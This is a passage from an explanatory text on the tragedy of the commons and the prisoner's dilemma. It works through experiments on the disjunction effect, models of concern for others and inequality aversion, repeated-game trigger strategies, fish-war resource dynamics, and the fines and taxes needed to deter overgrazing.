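No fixed set of payoffs for the four outcomes can explain those 18 cases. If kindness or guilt made light use the better choice in either or both columns of the table, the player would have chosen it in at least one of the informed versions. If heavy use is better in both columns, it is also better on average, whatever the player believes. The payoffs would have to depend on what the player knew, for instance because betraying a stranger who might be trusting them felt worse than betraying one who had already chosen.

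Some researchers went further and modelled the choices with the mathematics of quantum theory, because the uninformed participants' defection rate of 63% does not lie between the informed rates of 84% and 97%. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, argue that ordinary probability is enough. The uninformed rate has to lie between the other two only if each uninformed participant is privately certain of the opponent's choice and acts like someone who has been told it. People who are unsure may defect at a different rate, and Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model with such people can reproduce any three rates strictly between 0 and 1. That removes the conflict with probability theory, but a model that fits any three rates does not explain why people defect less often when unsure, as someone who followed the dominance argument would not.

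### Are the uninformed players making a mistake?

Shafir and Tversky suggested that people look for a reason to choose an option. A player who knows the other's move has a clear reason to defect, either to earn more if the other cooperated or to avoid the lowest prize if the other defected. A player who doesn't know the other's move has no such clear reason, and may not think through the two cases separately. *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (Croson, 1999) found the effect even in a game that was not a dilemma, which suggests that it has more to do with reasoning under uncertainty than with a wish to share.

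Another suggestion was "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their own choice could influence the opponent's, although they know that it cannot. An evidential reasoner, who treats their own choice as evidence of the opponent's, would produce the same pattern without any confusion about causes. Such a player might hold back while the opponent's choice was unknown, but would defect after learning it, because their own choice would no longer be evidence about it. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether causal or evidential decision theory is correct.

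Hristova and Grinberg (2010), in *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tried to make mistakes less likely. Participants knowingly played for points against a computer program. Some games had round prizes, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30, and others had awkward ones, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32. In a second experiment, the instructions added that the computer had fixed all its moves beforehand, so that participants would be less likely to feel they could influence those moves.

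Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, repeated the basic experiment with 72 students. Each played 150 rounds, supposedly against anonymous people on a local network, though no opponents existed. The table gives the cooperation rates from all three teams:

| Experiment | Other defected | Other cooperated | Other's choice unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
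| *Thinking through uncertainty* | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward prizes | 12% | 11% | 27% |
| The same, round prizes | 6% | 16% | 20% |
| Awkward prizes, moves fixed beforehand | 7% | 12% | 21% |
| Round prizes, moves fixed beforehand | 10% | 16% | 14% |
| Xin and colleagues | 20% | 30% | 36% |

With round prizes and fixed moves, the disjunction effect disappeared. That supports the idea that some people cooperate because they have not worked out the game. But the two experiments had only 33 and 27 participants, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The effect in the 2026 experiment was clear but much smaller than in the original. Uninformed players cooperated 6 percentage points more often than those who knew the other had cooperated, compared with 21 points in 1992.

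Random error alone does not fit the evidence well. In one standard model, *quantal response equilibrium*, players make mistakes but still choose better options more often than worse ones. *Translucent Players* (2014) argues that defection always has the higher expected money payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, so the model predicts cooperation less than half the time, however error-prone the players are. It therefore cannot explain the cooperation rates of up to 64% among online workers. It also cannot explain why uninformed players cooperate more than either informed group, because the expected cost of cooperating without information lies between its costs in the two known cases.

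### Do people return restraint?

A player who knows that the other has cooperated is in the same position as a herder who chooses second, after the first has held back. Self-interest still favours heavy use, but in experiments played for money, second movers often show restraint in return. Confusion over an unknown choice cannot explain this, because they already know what the other player chose.

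Researchers have run simultaneous and sequential versions of the game with female prisoners and female students, the American public radio station WBAA (2013) reported. When both women chose at the same time, 55% of the prisoners cooperated, compared with 37% of the students. In the sequential version, the second woman saw her partner's choice before making her own, so researchers could test whether she would take advantage of a partner she knew had cooperated.

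The informed players in the disjunction experiments faced much the same decision. In the original study, 16% returned the opponent's cooperation, and in the 2026 replication 30% did. The first figure is weak evidence of concern for the other player, since Hristova and Grinberg found that participants still cooperated in 11% to 16% of choices after a computer had cooperated. Points don't benefit a computer, so those participants must have been confused, following a habit or applying a fairness rule where it made little sense. The 30% is harder to explain this way, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

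### When the money table is not the payoff table

The other explanation for cooperation is that people understand the game and want something besides money. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) describes a theory in which players turn the "given" table of prizes into an "effective" one that guides their behaviour. The effective table can reflect the other person's earnings, a liking for equal outcomes and concern about later consequences. Two people offered the same prizes may therefore have different effective tables.

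Dawes (1980) wrote in *Social Dilemmas* that many people would not rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, and that few would take $500 for themselves and nothing for a friend if they could have $498 each. Dawes argued that anyone who chooses an action must, by definition, get more utility from it than from the alternative. If the action brings in less money, something other than money must be guiding the choice.

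Binmore, who rejected the twins argument, holds that dominance is nearly a matter of definition if payoffs are numbers that represent a player's choices. Suppose Herder 1 would graze heavily after learning that Herder 2 had done so, and also after learning that Herder 2 had held back. Heavy use gets the larger number in both columns because Herder 1 would choose it in both cases. Only the sure-thing principle is then needed to predict that Herder 1 will also graze heavily without knowing what Herder 2 has done. On this view, if a person cooperates in an experiment, the experimenter has written down the wrong payoffs, and the theory has not been refuted.

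A single act of restraint cannot count against the theory, because an observer can explain it by changing the table afterwards. But several choices by the same person can conflict with every possible table. The disjunction experiments found such conflicts because they tested the one step in the argument that is not a matter of definition.

Researchers can also measure concern for others before anyone plays. More than a week before their experiment, Xin and colleagues asked participants to make six decisions about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Those who gave the stranger more weight later defected less often in all three versions of the game. The correlations were modest, between −0.28 and −0.36, but they show that concern for others helps predict players' choices and isn't just a label applied to them afterwards. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* reports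 a similar pattern in commons experiments, where people who favour themselves in such tests harvest more than people who also value the other person's share.

### How much concern for the other is enough?

Suppose the numbers in the herders' table are money, and each herder's true payoff is his or her own money plus a weight w times the other's. Heavy use earns a herder 10 and costs the other 30, so it changes the herder's payoff by

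10 − 30w.

The gain from switching to heavy use is zero when w, the weight each herder gives the other's payoff, is 1/3. At that weight heavy use is no longer strictly dominant, and above it light use is strictly dominant. With a weight of 1/2, for example, a herder beside a light user gets 50 + 25 = 75 from light use and 60 + 10 = 70 from heavy use. Beside a heavy user, he gets 20 + 30 = 50 from light use and 30 + 15 = 45 from heavy use. The harm in this table is separable, so the same weight is enough in both columns, and the herders need not know anything about each other.

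If this kind of concern explains cooperation, people should cooperate more when cooperation requires less concern. The experiments by Gächter and colleagues fit that prediction fairly well. In the first game in their table, a weight of 0.28 is enough to make cooperation the better choice in both columns. In the last, the weight must be above 0.9. Among students, 49% cooperated in the first game and 28% in the last. The difference was smaller among the online workers who played one game each, of whom 61% cooperated in the first and 53% in the last.

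*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures the required concern slightly differently, by adding a fraction α of the total benefit to each player's payoff. The *selfishness level* of a game is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium. A herder who switches from mutual restraint to heavy use gains 10 and lowers the total by 20, so the selfishness level of the herders' table is 10/20, or 1/2. This agrees with the weight of 1/3, because the total includes the herder's own money. The herder's own money therefore counts one and a half times, while the other's counts half, which is a third as much.

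More herders need more concern. If n herders share the damage equally, with the same benefit of 40 and damage of 60 as before, heavy use gains its user 40 − 60/n and still lowers the total by 20. The selfishness level is then

2 − 3/n,

which is 1/2 for two herders, 1.7 for ten and 1.97 for a hundred. In terms of w, each herder must give every other herder's money a weight of about 0.63 in a group of ten, and nearly 2/3 in a very large group.

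If herders can choose any amount, however, Apt and Schäfer find that the selfishness level of the tragedy of the commons is infinite, so no finite share of the total benefit is enough to make the best outcome an equilibrium. In the yield model, suppose both herders take 1/4 of the pasture's capacity, which gives the highest total, and then one takes a little more, 1/4 + e. That herder gains e/4 − e², while the total falls by only e². For e = 0.01, the gain is 24 times the loss to the total. The ratio grows without limit as e shrinks, so for any finite α, the herder still benefits from a small enough increase.

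An infinite selfishness level sounds worse than it is. If each herder gives the other's payoff a weight w, each takes

1/(3 + w)

in equilibrium. Purely selfish herders take 1/3 each, and a weight of 1/3 reduces this to 0.3. On the scale where mutual restraint gives 50, each herder then gets 48 instead of 44.4. Only herders who value each other's payoff as much as their own would take exactly 1/4, but moderate concern brings them most of the way.

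### Disliking unequal outcomes

People may care less about the other player's total than about how much it differs from their own. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of this in 1999, in which a player loses an amount g for each unit he or she is ahead and an amount e for each unit he or she is behind.

In the herders' table, only the unequal outcomes change. The lone heavy user is 40 ahead, so T falls from 60 to 60 − 40g. The lone light user is 40 behind, so S falls from 20 to 20 − 40e. If g is 1/4, T equals R, at 50, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. If g is any larger, T is below R and the game is a stag hunt. A dislike of being behind cannot produce this change, because it only makes holding back alone less attractive.

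An altruist who puts a weight above 1/3 on the other's money would graze lightly even beside a heavy user. A herder who dislikes inequality would hold back only if the other did. Unconditional altruism this strong seems uncommon, since only 3% of people in the original disjunction experiment and 20% in the replication cooperated after learning that the other player had defected. But the prizes in both experiments differed from the herders' payoffs, and at the replication's average prizes, an altruist would have needed a weight of about 0.6 to cooperate with a defector.

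Inequality aversion also makes a herder's choice depend on how much they trust the other to hold back. With g and e both at 1/2, T is 40 and S is 0, so light use is better only if the herder is more than 75% sure that the other will hold back. If only one herder dislikes being ahead, both still graze heavily, as in the earlier example where only Herder 2's T fell.

This makes the laboratory results harder to explain with the model. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, and that g is less than 1. Under those assumptions, a herder would show restraint only if more than 62.5% sure that the other would too. In the four games closest to the herders' table, average cooperation was 41% among students and about 55% among online workers. A player who disliked inequality and expected those rates would have defected, so the cooperators must have been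 more optimistic about their partners or had another motive.

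## When does repeated play make restraint stable?

Two herders who share a pasture usually meet there again. Suppose they make the choice in the herders' table every year, and each learns the other's choice before choosing again. In any one year, heavy use still gives a herder 10 more than light use, whatever the other does. But a herder's choice this year can now change what the other does in later years.

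A strategy in the repeated game is a plan for every year that can depend on everything that has happened so far. No plan is dominant if the herders care enough about the future, because the best plan depends on the neighbour's. A herder does best to graze heavily every year if the neighbour will always do so, but may lose more than they gain by it if the neighbour holds back only as long as they do.

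### What a trigger rule requires

The simplest conditional plan, which game theorists call *grim trigger*, is to graze lightly until either herder grazes heavily, and then to graze heavily forever. If both herders follow it, each gets 50 every year. A herder who breaks it gets 60 once and then at most 30 a year, because the neighbour grazes heavily from then on. Cheating gains 10 once and loses at least 20 in every later year.

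The discount factor δ is the weight of next year's payoff against this year's. A payoff two years away has a weight of δ², and so on, so a loss of 20 in every year from next year onwards is worth 20δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating does not pay if

20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10,

which means that δ must be at least 1/3. For other payoffs, Li and colleagues give the threshold as (T − R)/(T − P).

A threshold of 1/3 is low. The discount factor can include the chance that there is a next round. A herder who values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's, and sees an 80% chance that both herders will still share the pasture, has a discount factor of 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, well above the threshold. Lise estimated such thresholds, called critical discount factors, for villages in northern India.

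However, the calculation assumes that the neighbour notices at once. If the neighbour takes k years to discover heavy grazing, the cheater gains 10 in each of those years before the losses begin, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/3. The discount factor must then be at least 0.58 for a delay of two years, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten.

Larger groups also need more patience. Suppose n herders share the damage equally, with the same benefit of 40 and damage of 60 for each heavy user, and all of them graze heavily for ever once anyone has done so. The threshold is then

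(40 − 60/n)/(60 − 60/n),

which is 0.63 for ten herders and approaches 2/3 as the group grows. All of them must also be willing to give up the pasture because one person cheated, and they have to notice that one person's heavy use.

A threat deters overuse only if the other herder believes it. After a breach of the trigger rule, each herder expects the other to graze heavily, and the best reply to heavy grazing is to graze heavily too, so both would carry out the threat. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the players' plans remain best replies to each other after every possible history, including those in which somebody has cheated.

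Tit-for-tat, which starts with light use and then copies the other player's last choice, generally fails this test. If Herder 1 cheats once and both then follow tit-for-tat, they take turns being the only heavy user, and Herder 2 gets 60, then 20, then 60 again. Herder 2 would get 50 every year by overlooking the offence. That is worth more for any discount factor above 1/3, so Herder 2 would rather not punish.

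Temporary punishment can be enough to sustain restraint. If both herders graze heavily for one year after a breach and then return to light use, a herder who cheats gains 10 and loses 20 a year later, so restraint is stable only if δ is at least 1/2. With two years of punishment, the threshold falls to about 0.37.

### The folk theorem and its cost

In 1971 the economist James Friedman proved a much more general result. If a set of average payoffs is reachable and gives each player more than a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game does, then players who are patient enough can get those payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game repeated forever. This is a version of the *folk theorem*, so called because game theorists knew of such results before anyone published them. For the herders, it covers every reachable pair of average payoffs in which each gets more than 30.

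Some of these arrangements are unfair. Herder 2 could graze lightly every year while Herder 1 does so only every other year. This gives the same averages of 55 and 35 that two programs could enforce. If any departure from this pattern leads to permanent overuse, neither herder gains by departing when δ is at least about 0.77.

Permanent overuse also remains an equilibrium, however patient the herders are. If each plans to graze heavily every year whatever the other does, a herder who switches to light use gets 20 instead of 30 that year and doesn't change the other's later behavior. Repetition can therefore make restraint an equilibrium, but only one of many.

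### Will the herders risk restraint?

A herder who is patient enough for the trigger rule may still doubt that the neighbour will follow it. Suppose each herder chooses between the trigger rule and constant heavy use, and δ is 1/2. Averaging over the years, with later years counting for less, gives these payoffs:

| | Herder 2: trigger rule | Herder 2: always heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1: trigger rule** | 50, 50 | 25, 45 |
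| **Herder 1: always heavy** | 45, 25 | 30, 30 |

This is a stag hunt. If Herder 1 thinks Herder 2 is equally likely to choose either plan, each plan gives Herder 1 an average of 37.5.

Researchers use this even chance as a stricter test. Restraint is *risk dominant* if the trigger rule is the better plan against someone who is equally likely to follow it or to overuse the commons every time. This requires δ to be at least

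(T − R + P − S)/(T − S),

which is 20/40, or 1/2, in the herders' table. Unlike the first threshold, this one depends on S, the payoff from holding back alone. If S fell from 20 to 0, the trigger rule would still be an equilibrium at a discount factor of 1/3, but the risk threshold would rise to 2/3.

It is also possible to calculate how confident a herder must be. In the herders' table, the trigger rule is the better plan if the chance that the neighbour also follows it is above

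(1 − δ)/(2δ).

For restraint to be worth trying, the chance that the neighbour will reciprocate must be at least 75% when δ is 0.4, about 17% when it is 0.75, and just under 6% when it is 0.9. A very patient herder can therefore expect to gain from trying restraint even with a neighbour who will probably overgraze, because a failed attempt loses 10 once and a successful one gains 20 a year.

### What people do in repeated games

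Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested both thresholds with 266 students at New York University. Two students played a prisoner's dilemma together, and after each round a computer continued the game with a fixed probability, either 1/2 or 3/4. When a game ended, the students got new partners and began another. Each played between 23 and 77 games, so they had time to learn. T was always 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, while R differed between sessions:

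| R | Chance of another round | Trigger threshold | Risk threshold | Cooperation in first rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 85% |

The differences grew with experience. When the chance of another round was below both thresholds, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in the earliest games to about 6% in games that began after 110 rounds of play. When the chance was above the trigger threshold but below the risk threshold, cooperation fell from 31% to 22%. When it was above both, cooperation rose from 47% to 71%. Players therefore often failed to sustain restraint when it was possible in equilibrium but too risky to try.

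A larger body of data supports this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. They used these data to predict first-round cooperation in a game that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had studied in 1978, whose payoffs match the herders' table after a change of scale. The predictions are:

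| Chance of another round | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the chance of meeting again, but people who have played fifteen games respond to it strongly. When that chance is 0.5, the herders' risk threshold, about half of these experienced players start with restraint.

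Meeting the risk threshold does not guarantee cooperation either. Three of the pooled treatments had a 7/8 chance of another round, which put them above their thresholds. In the seventh game, first-round cooperation was 86% in the treatment with a threshold of 0.4, but only 30% and 35% in the two with thresholds of 0.8. Cooperation depends on how far the chance of another round exceeds the threshold, and people seem to need a wide margin.

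The theory explains these results better than a simple tendency to be nice does. The review found that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most play, while hardly anyone cooperated unconditionally. People who gave more money away in a separate task cooperated more when repetition could not sustain cooperation, but not when it could. Concern for others, which helps explain restraint in one-shot games, therefore seems to matter less when future payoffs already give people a reason to hold back.

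Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel found in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* that participants generally predicted the other player's actions accurately, but still varied substantially in their beliefs about that player's overall strategy. Some of the variation in play has other causes. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko had people play against robots, so concern for the opponent's earnings could not explain cooperation. Cognitive differences predicted who made mistakes, and non-cognitive differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperating.

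### A known last round

Suppose the herders know that their lease ends after exactly ten years. In year ten, restraint can't be rewarded later, so both graze heavily. In year nine, both know that they will graze heavily in year ten whatever they do now, so restraint again brings no later reward. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year. By this argument, called *backward induction*, both graze heavily from the start and collect 300 each over the ten years, ignoring discounting, instead of the 500 each they would get if both held back.

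The argument holds for a lease of any length, as long as both herders know when it ends. If each year has the same chance of being the last, they never know that they are in the last year, so the argument cannot begin. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with fixed-length games of the same expected length, and found more cooperation when the ending was random. Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues later ran an experiment in which people contributed to a common pool. They found no such difference in average contributions, although contributions dropped more towards the end when the length was fixed.

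Backward induction also requires each herder to be sure how the other reasons. The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt can restore cooperation for a time. Suppose Herder 1 sees a small chance ε that Herder 2 follows the trigger rule without thinking ahead, and otherwise expects Herder 2 to graze heavily every year. Herder 1 could start with restraint, continue only if Herder 2 does the same, and switch to heavy use in the last year. Over H years, this beats constant heavy use if

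ε > 1/(2H − 1).

Over ten years, a chance of just over 5% is enough that it is no longer an equilibrium for every calculating herder to overgraze from the first year. Over fifty years, a chance of about 1% is enough.

A calculating herder then has a reason to act like someone who follows the trigger rule, because the first year of heavy grazing would reveal the pretence and end the neighbour's restraint. Near the end of the lease, too few years remain for the pretence to be worthwhile, and restraint breaks down. In the 1982 model, the number of rounds with defection has an upper limit that depends on the amount of doubt but not on the length of the game.

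People's behaviour in such games looks much like this at first. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, re-analysed earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which students played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds with a new partner each time. Mutual cooperation paid 51 and mutual defection 39 in every game. In the "easy" version, T was 63 and S was 22. In the "difficult" version, T was 87 and S was 5. The second column of the table gives the confidence a player needs for grim trigger to be as good as constant defection:

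| Game | Confidence needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game produced statistically indistinguishable rates of initial cooperation, as one would expect if people respond to the risk of trying restraint. A common explanation of cooperation in long games is that people cannot reason backwards through many rounds, but in that case the eight-round game should have produced more initial cooperation. In the herders' table, the confidence needed to try restraint over H years is 1/(2(H − 1)), which is 17% for four years and 7% for eight.

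Restraint did unravel, but slowly. With experience, most players came to cooperate until a certain round and defect from then on, or from their partner's first defection if that came sooner. In the easy eight-round game, among pairs whose cooperation lasted past the first round, the most common round for it to end came about one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues then simulated 1,000 games with a model of how each participant learned. In the easy eight-round game, some cooperation remained in the early rounds but was still declining. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below 10%. Removing the most cooperative players had only a limited effect, so a few unusually cooperative people, like those in the 1982 model, do not seem to be the main reason for the slow decline.

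A known ending also matters less when players can react quickly. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, let players change their choices at any moment during a 60-second game and paid them continuously. In most versions, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. When they divided the game into eight parts, the rate was less than half as high, and in one-shot games it was close to zero. In the herders' game, if the neighbour can react within a day instead of a year, a herder who starts grazing heavily gains only a small fraction of 10 before the neighbour responds. Faster reactions also reduce the gain from being first to cheat at the end.

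### Mistakes and bad seasons

The trigger rule works badly when herders cannot tell overgrazing from bad luck. Li and colleagues point out that a natural fluctuation in a resource can look like defection and set off permanent overuse.

Suppose δ is 0.9, and in one year out of ten drought thins the grass so much that both herders think someone has overgrazed. Under grim trigger, each averages only about 40.5, with later years again counting for less. False alarms remove nearly half of the gain from restraint, though nobody has cheated. If the herders instead punish for one year and then return to light use, each averages about 48.3. Cheating would still leave a herder worse off, because the certain punishment next year would take away more than the 10 gained. The herders must punish even when they suspect a drought, because otherwise one of them could overgraze every year and blame the weather.

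People seem to adjust in the right direction, becoming more forgiving when errors occur. In an experiment by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, described in Dal Bó and Fréchette's review, the computer reversed each player's choice with probability 1/8. Plans that tolerated an apparent defection or later forgave it accounted for 47% of play without these errors and 74% with them.

In that experiment, both players saw the same altered choices, but herders sharing a pasture may each see only the grass on their own side. A herder who punishes a neighbour after a bad year looks like a cheat if the neighbour's grass was fine, and the neighbour may retaliate.

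The evidence on such private information is mixed. In an experiment with only 16 people, Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder occasionally gave both players a low payoff at random. Players cooperated in 68% of their choices when they learned afterwards that this had happened, but in only 21% when they did not. In a later experiment, Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette gave players false information about the other's choice one time in ten. First-round cooperation in the last four games was 61% when only the recipient saw this information, 73% when both players saw it, and 65% when there were no errors. So occasional private errors need not destroy restraint, at least when the chance of another round is 0.9, as it was in this experiment.

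### When the stock changes

So far, the pasture's payoffs have been the same every year. In a real pasture or fishery, what users take this year affects how much is there next year. In 1980 the economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman analysed a "fish war" in which two countries fish the same stock for ever.

Measure the stock so that it would stay at 1 without fishing. If the stock is x and the countries catch c₁ and c₂, next year's stock is

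(x − c₁ − c₂)ᵃ,

where a is a number between 0 and 1. Each country's payoff in a year is the logarithm of its catch. Suppose a is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

If the countries managed the fishery jointly, they would leave a share aδ = 0.45 of the stock in the water each year. The stock would settle at 0.45, and each country would catch 27.5% of it. When each country instead chooses its own best catch, given how the other responds to the stock, they leave a share of only

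aδ/(2 − aδ) = 0.45/1.55 ≈ 0.29,

and the stock settles at 0.29. Each country now takes about 35.5% of the stock but catches less fish, about 0.103 a year instead of 0.124. Both would like a larger stock, but a country that leaves more fish in the water knows that the other will catch part of the increase.

Repetition doesn't solve the countries' problem here, even though they meet for ever and are very patient, because each country's catch depends only on the current stock. Plans that depend only on the current state are called *Markov strategies*. If the stock is 0.3, a country fishes in the same way whether the other has just broken a promise or kept one for twenty years. On the herders' pasture, which doesn't change from year to year, the only equilibrium in Markov strategies is heavy use every year.

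Scarcity can still discourage overuse if it changes the payoffs. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models a resource for which heavy use is the dominant strategy while the resource is abundant. The resource collapses if holding back alone is no better than joining in the overuse, even when the resource is almost gone. If holding back alone is better at that point, as in Chicken, the resource can settle at a positive level or swing endlessly between abundance and near-exhaustion. The paper also adds groups that always consume heavily, whose leaders consider the resource's long-run level when choosing how fast to extract. That level falls as the number of these groups grows, but under some conditions it never reaches zero.

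### What threats add, and how depletion can weaken them

The two fishing countries can do better if they respond to each other's past catches. For example, each could take its 27.5% until one takes more, after which both return to the fish war permanently. The best way to cheat is to take about 40% of the stock once. With a growth exponent of 0.5, neither country gains by cheating if the discount factor is at least about 0.55, so countries with a discount factor of 0.9 could easily sustain joint management. As on the pasture, the fish war also remains an equilibrium.

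People do not always use such threats. In an experiment by Emanuel Vespa, described in Dal Bó and Fréchette's review, participants took from a common pool that grew back at a fixed rate. They most often decided how much to take based only on the current stock, as in the fish war, though they did so less often as the payoff from the best joint outcome rose. In simpler games with a changing state, Vespa and Alistair Wilson found that people often responded to past behaviour.

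In the fish war, the threat is equally strong at every stock size, because logarithmic payoffs depend only on proportional changes in the catch. Other resources lack this property. Suppose soil erosion shrinks all the payoffs in the herders' table by 40% every year, whatever the herders do. The losses from punishment then shrink too, and a herder with a discount factor of 0.5 behaves like one with a factor of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. That is below 1/3, so the trigger rule no longer works. If the pasture were recovering instead, the threat would be stronger.

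A user who can take everything at once may also have little to fear from punishment. Suppose a herder can strip the pasture for a single payoff of X, after which neither herder ever gets anything from it. Holding back is better only if

δ ≥ (X − 50)/X.

If X is 60, the threshold is only 1/6, because losing the whole pasture is a harsher punishment than permanent overuse. If X is 200, the threshold is 3/4. Depletion can strengthen or weaken restraint, depending on how much a cheater can take before the resource is gone. Li and colleagues note that even a sole owner may rationally liquidate a resource that grows more slowly than money invested elsewhere.

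Users who expect a resource to run out soon are also close to a known last round. Faysse (2005), in *Coping with the Tragedy of the Commons*, describes a fishery that lasts for two seasons, where the best joint plan is to catch nothing in the first season so that the stock can grow. Suppose the fish left behind increase by half, and two fishers share the second season's catch equally. Each fish left is then worth 1.5 fish to the pair but only 0.75 to the fisher who left it, so each fisher prefers to catch it now. The proportions are the same as in the one-shot herders' game, where a herder gives up 40 to save the pair 60.

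Experiments suggest that people respond to such changes in the value of the future. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's review, Andrew Kloosterman found that players cooperated more at the start when they were more likely to move later to a game that favoured cooperation. In Christian Rojas's experiment, participants acted as sellers who could earn more by jointly limiting their output. They were less likely to restrain output when they learned that demand would be high, which made cheating more profitable that round, and more likely to restrain it again when demand fell.

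## What must outside enforcement change, and what can go wrong with it?

In a one-shot game, the herders can't bind themselves with promises or retaliate the next year. But an authority with power over both, such as a village council, can change the payoffs so that a herder no longer gains 10 from heavy use.

### How large must a fine be?

Suppose the council fines anyone who grazes heavily. In the herders' payoff table, a herder gains 10 by grazing heavily, whatever the other does, so any fine above 10 makes light use strictly dominant. With a fine of 15, a herder beside a light user gets 50 from light use and 45 from heavy use. Beside a heavy user, he gets 20 from light use and 15 from heavy use. Both herders therefore graze lightly and get 50 each, and neither pays the fine.

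If the council catches only some heavy users, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 10 to deter overgrazing. If it catches one heavy user in five, the fine must be above 50, and if it catches one in twenty, the fine must be above 200. The herders may not have that much. When both overgraze, each has only 30 to lose, so even a fine that took everything would deter them only if the chance of being caught was above one third.

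Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which equals the harm a user does to others. Heavy use lowers the other herder's payoff by 30, so the tax would be 30, and heavy use would change the user's payoff by 10 − 30 = −20. This is also the change in total benefit, so the herder now has the same incentive as someone who owned the whole pasture. A fine of 15 works just as well here, because each herder has only two options and any charge above 10 reverses the choice.

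The two charges would have different effects if the herders' gains varied. If one herder gained 35 from heavy use and the other still lost 30, heavy use would raise the total by 5. The herder would still choose it under the tax, but a fine of 50 would deter him. If the gain were only 20, heavy use would lower the total, and a fine of 15 would be too small to stop it. To set the tax, the council needs to know the harm to the other herder, while finding the smallest fine that works requires knowing how much a herder gains from heavy use.

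The tax rate matters more when herders can choose any amount. In the yield model, with a tax of t per unit of herd, each herder takes (1 − t)/3 in equilibrium. A tax of 1/4, equal to the damage one more unit does to the other herd at the best total, reduces each herder's take from 1/3 to the ideal 1/4. A tax of 1/2 reduces it to 1/6, which is too little. Faysse notes that, in general, a tax that is too low leaves some overuse and one that is too high causes underuse.

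Herders pay this tax even when they take the right amount. On the scale where mutual restraint gives each herder 50, each pays 25 and keeps 25, which is less than the 44.4 each would get without regulation. The tax benefits them only if the council returns enough of the money and each herder's refund does not depend on what that herder paid. For example, the council could give each herder the tax that the other paid.

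### A fine that changes the game but doesn't solve it

On the yield-model pasture with payoffs of T = 20, R = 18, P = 16 and S = 15, heavy use gains a herder 2 beside a light user but only 1 beside a heavy user. A fine of 1.5 is large enough to remove one of these gains but not the other:

| | Herder 2: light use | Herder 2: heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| **Herder 1: light use** | 18, 18 | 15, 18.5 |
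| **Herder 1: heavy use** | 18.5, 15 | 14.5, 14.5 |

This is a game of Chicken. It has two equilibria in which neither herder randomises. In each, one herder overgrazes, pays the fine and still gets 18.5, while the other holds back and gets 15. Only an expected fine above 2 makes restraint the better choice for both herders, whatever the other does.

In general, the expected fine must exceed both T − R and P − S. If P − S is larger, a fine between the two produces a stag hunt. In the prisoners' story, T − R is one year and P − S is five years. A penalty equivalent to three years would make silence the best reply to silence, but two prisoners who expected each other to confess would still confess.

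### Ostrom's games and the mistaken authority

Many writers have concluded from Hardin's argument that users of a commons need a powerful government. The political scientist William Ophuls, for example, wrote in 1973 that the case for a government with major coercive powers was overwhelming. In *Reflections on the Commons*, a 1990 chapter, Ostrom used five small games to examine the assumptions behind this advice.

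In the first game, two herders get 10 each if both graze lightly and 0 each if both graze heavily. If only one grazes heavily, that herder gets 11 and the other gets −1. Grazing heavily is the dominant choice because it earns a herder 1 more whatever the other does. In the second game, a central authority fines every herder who grazes heavily 2 and never makes a mistake. Grazing heavily now leaves a herder 1 worse off, so both graze lightly and get 10 each.

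The third game allows for mistakes. The authority fines a heavy user with probability y and wrongly fines a light user with probability x. Beside a light user, a herder averages 10 − 2x from light use and 11 − 2y from heavy use. Beside a heavy user, the averages are −1 − 2x and −2y. In both cases light use is better if

2(y − x) > 1.

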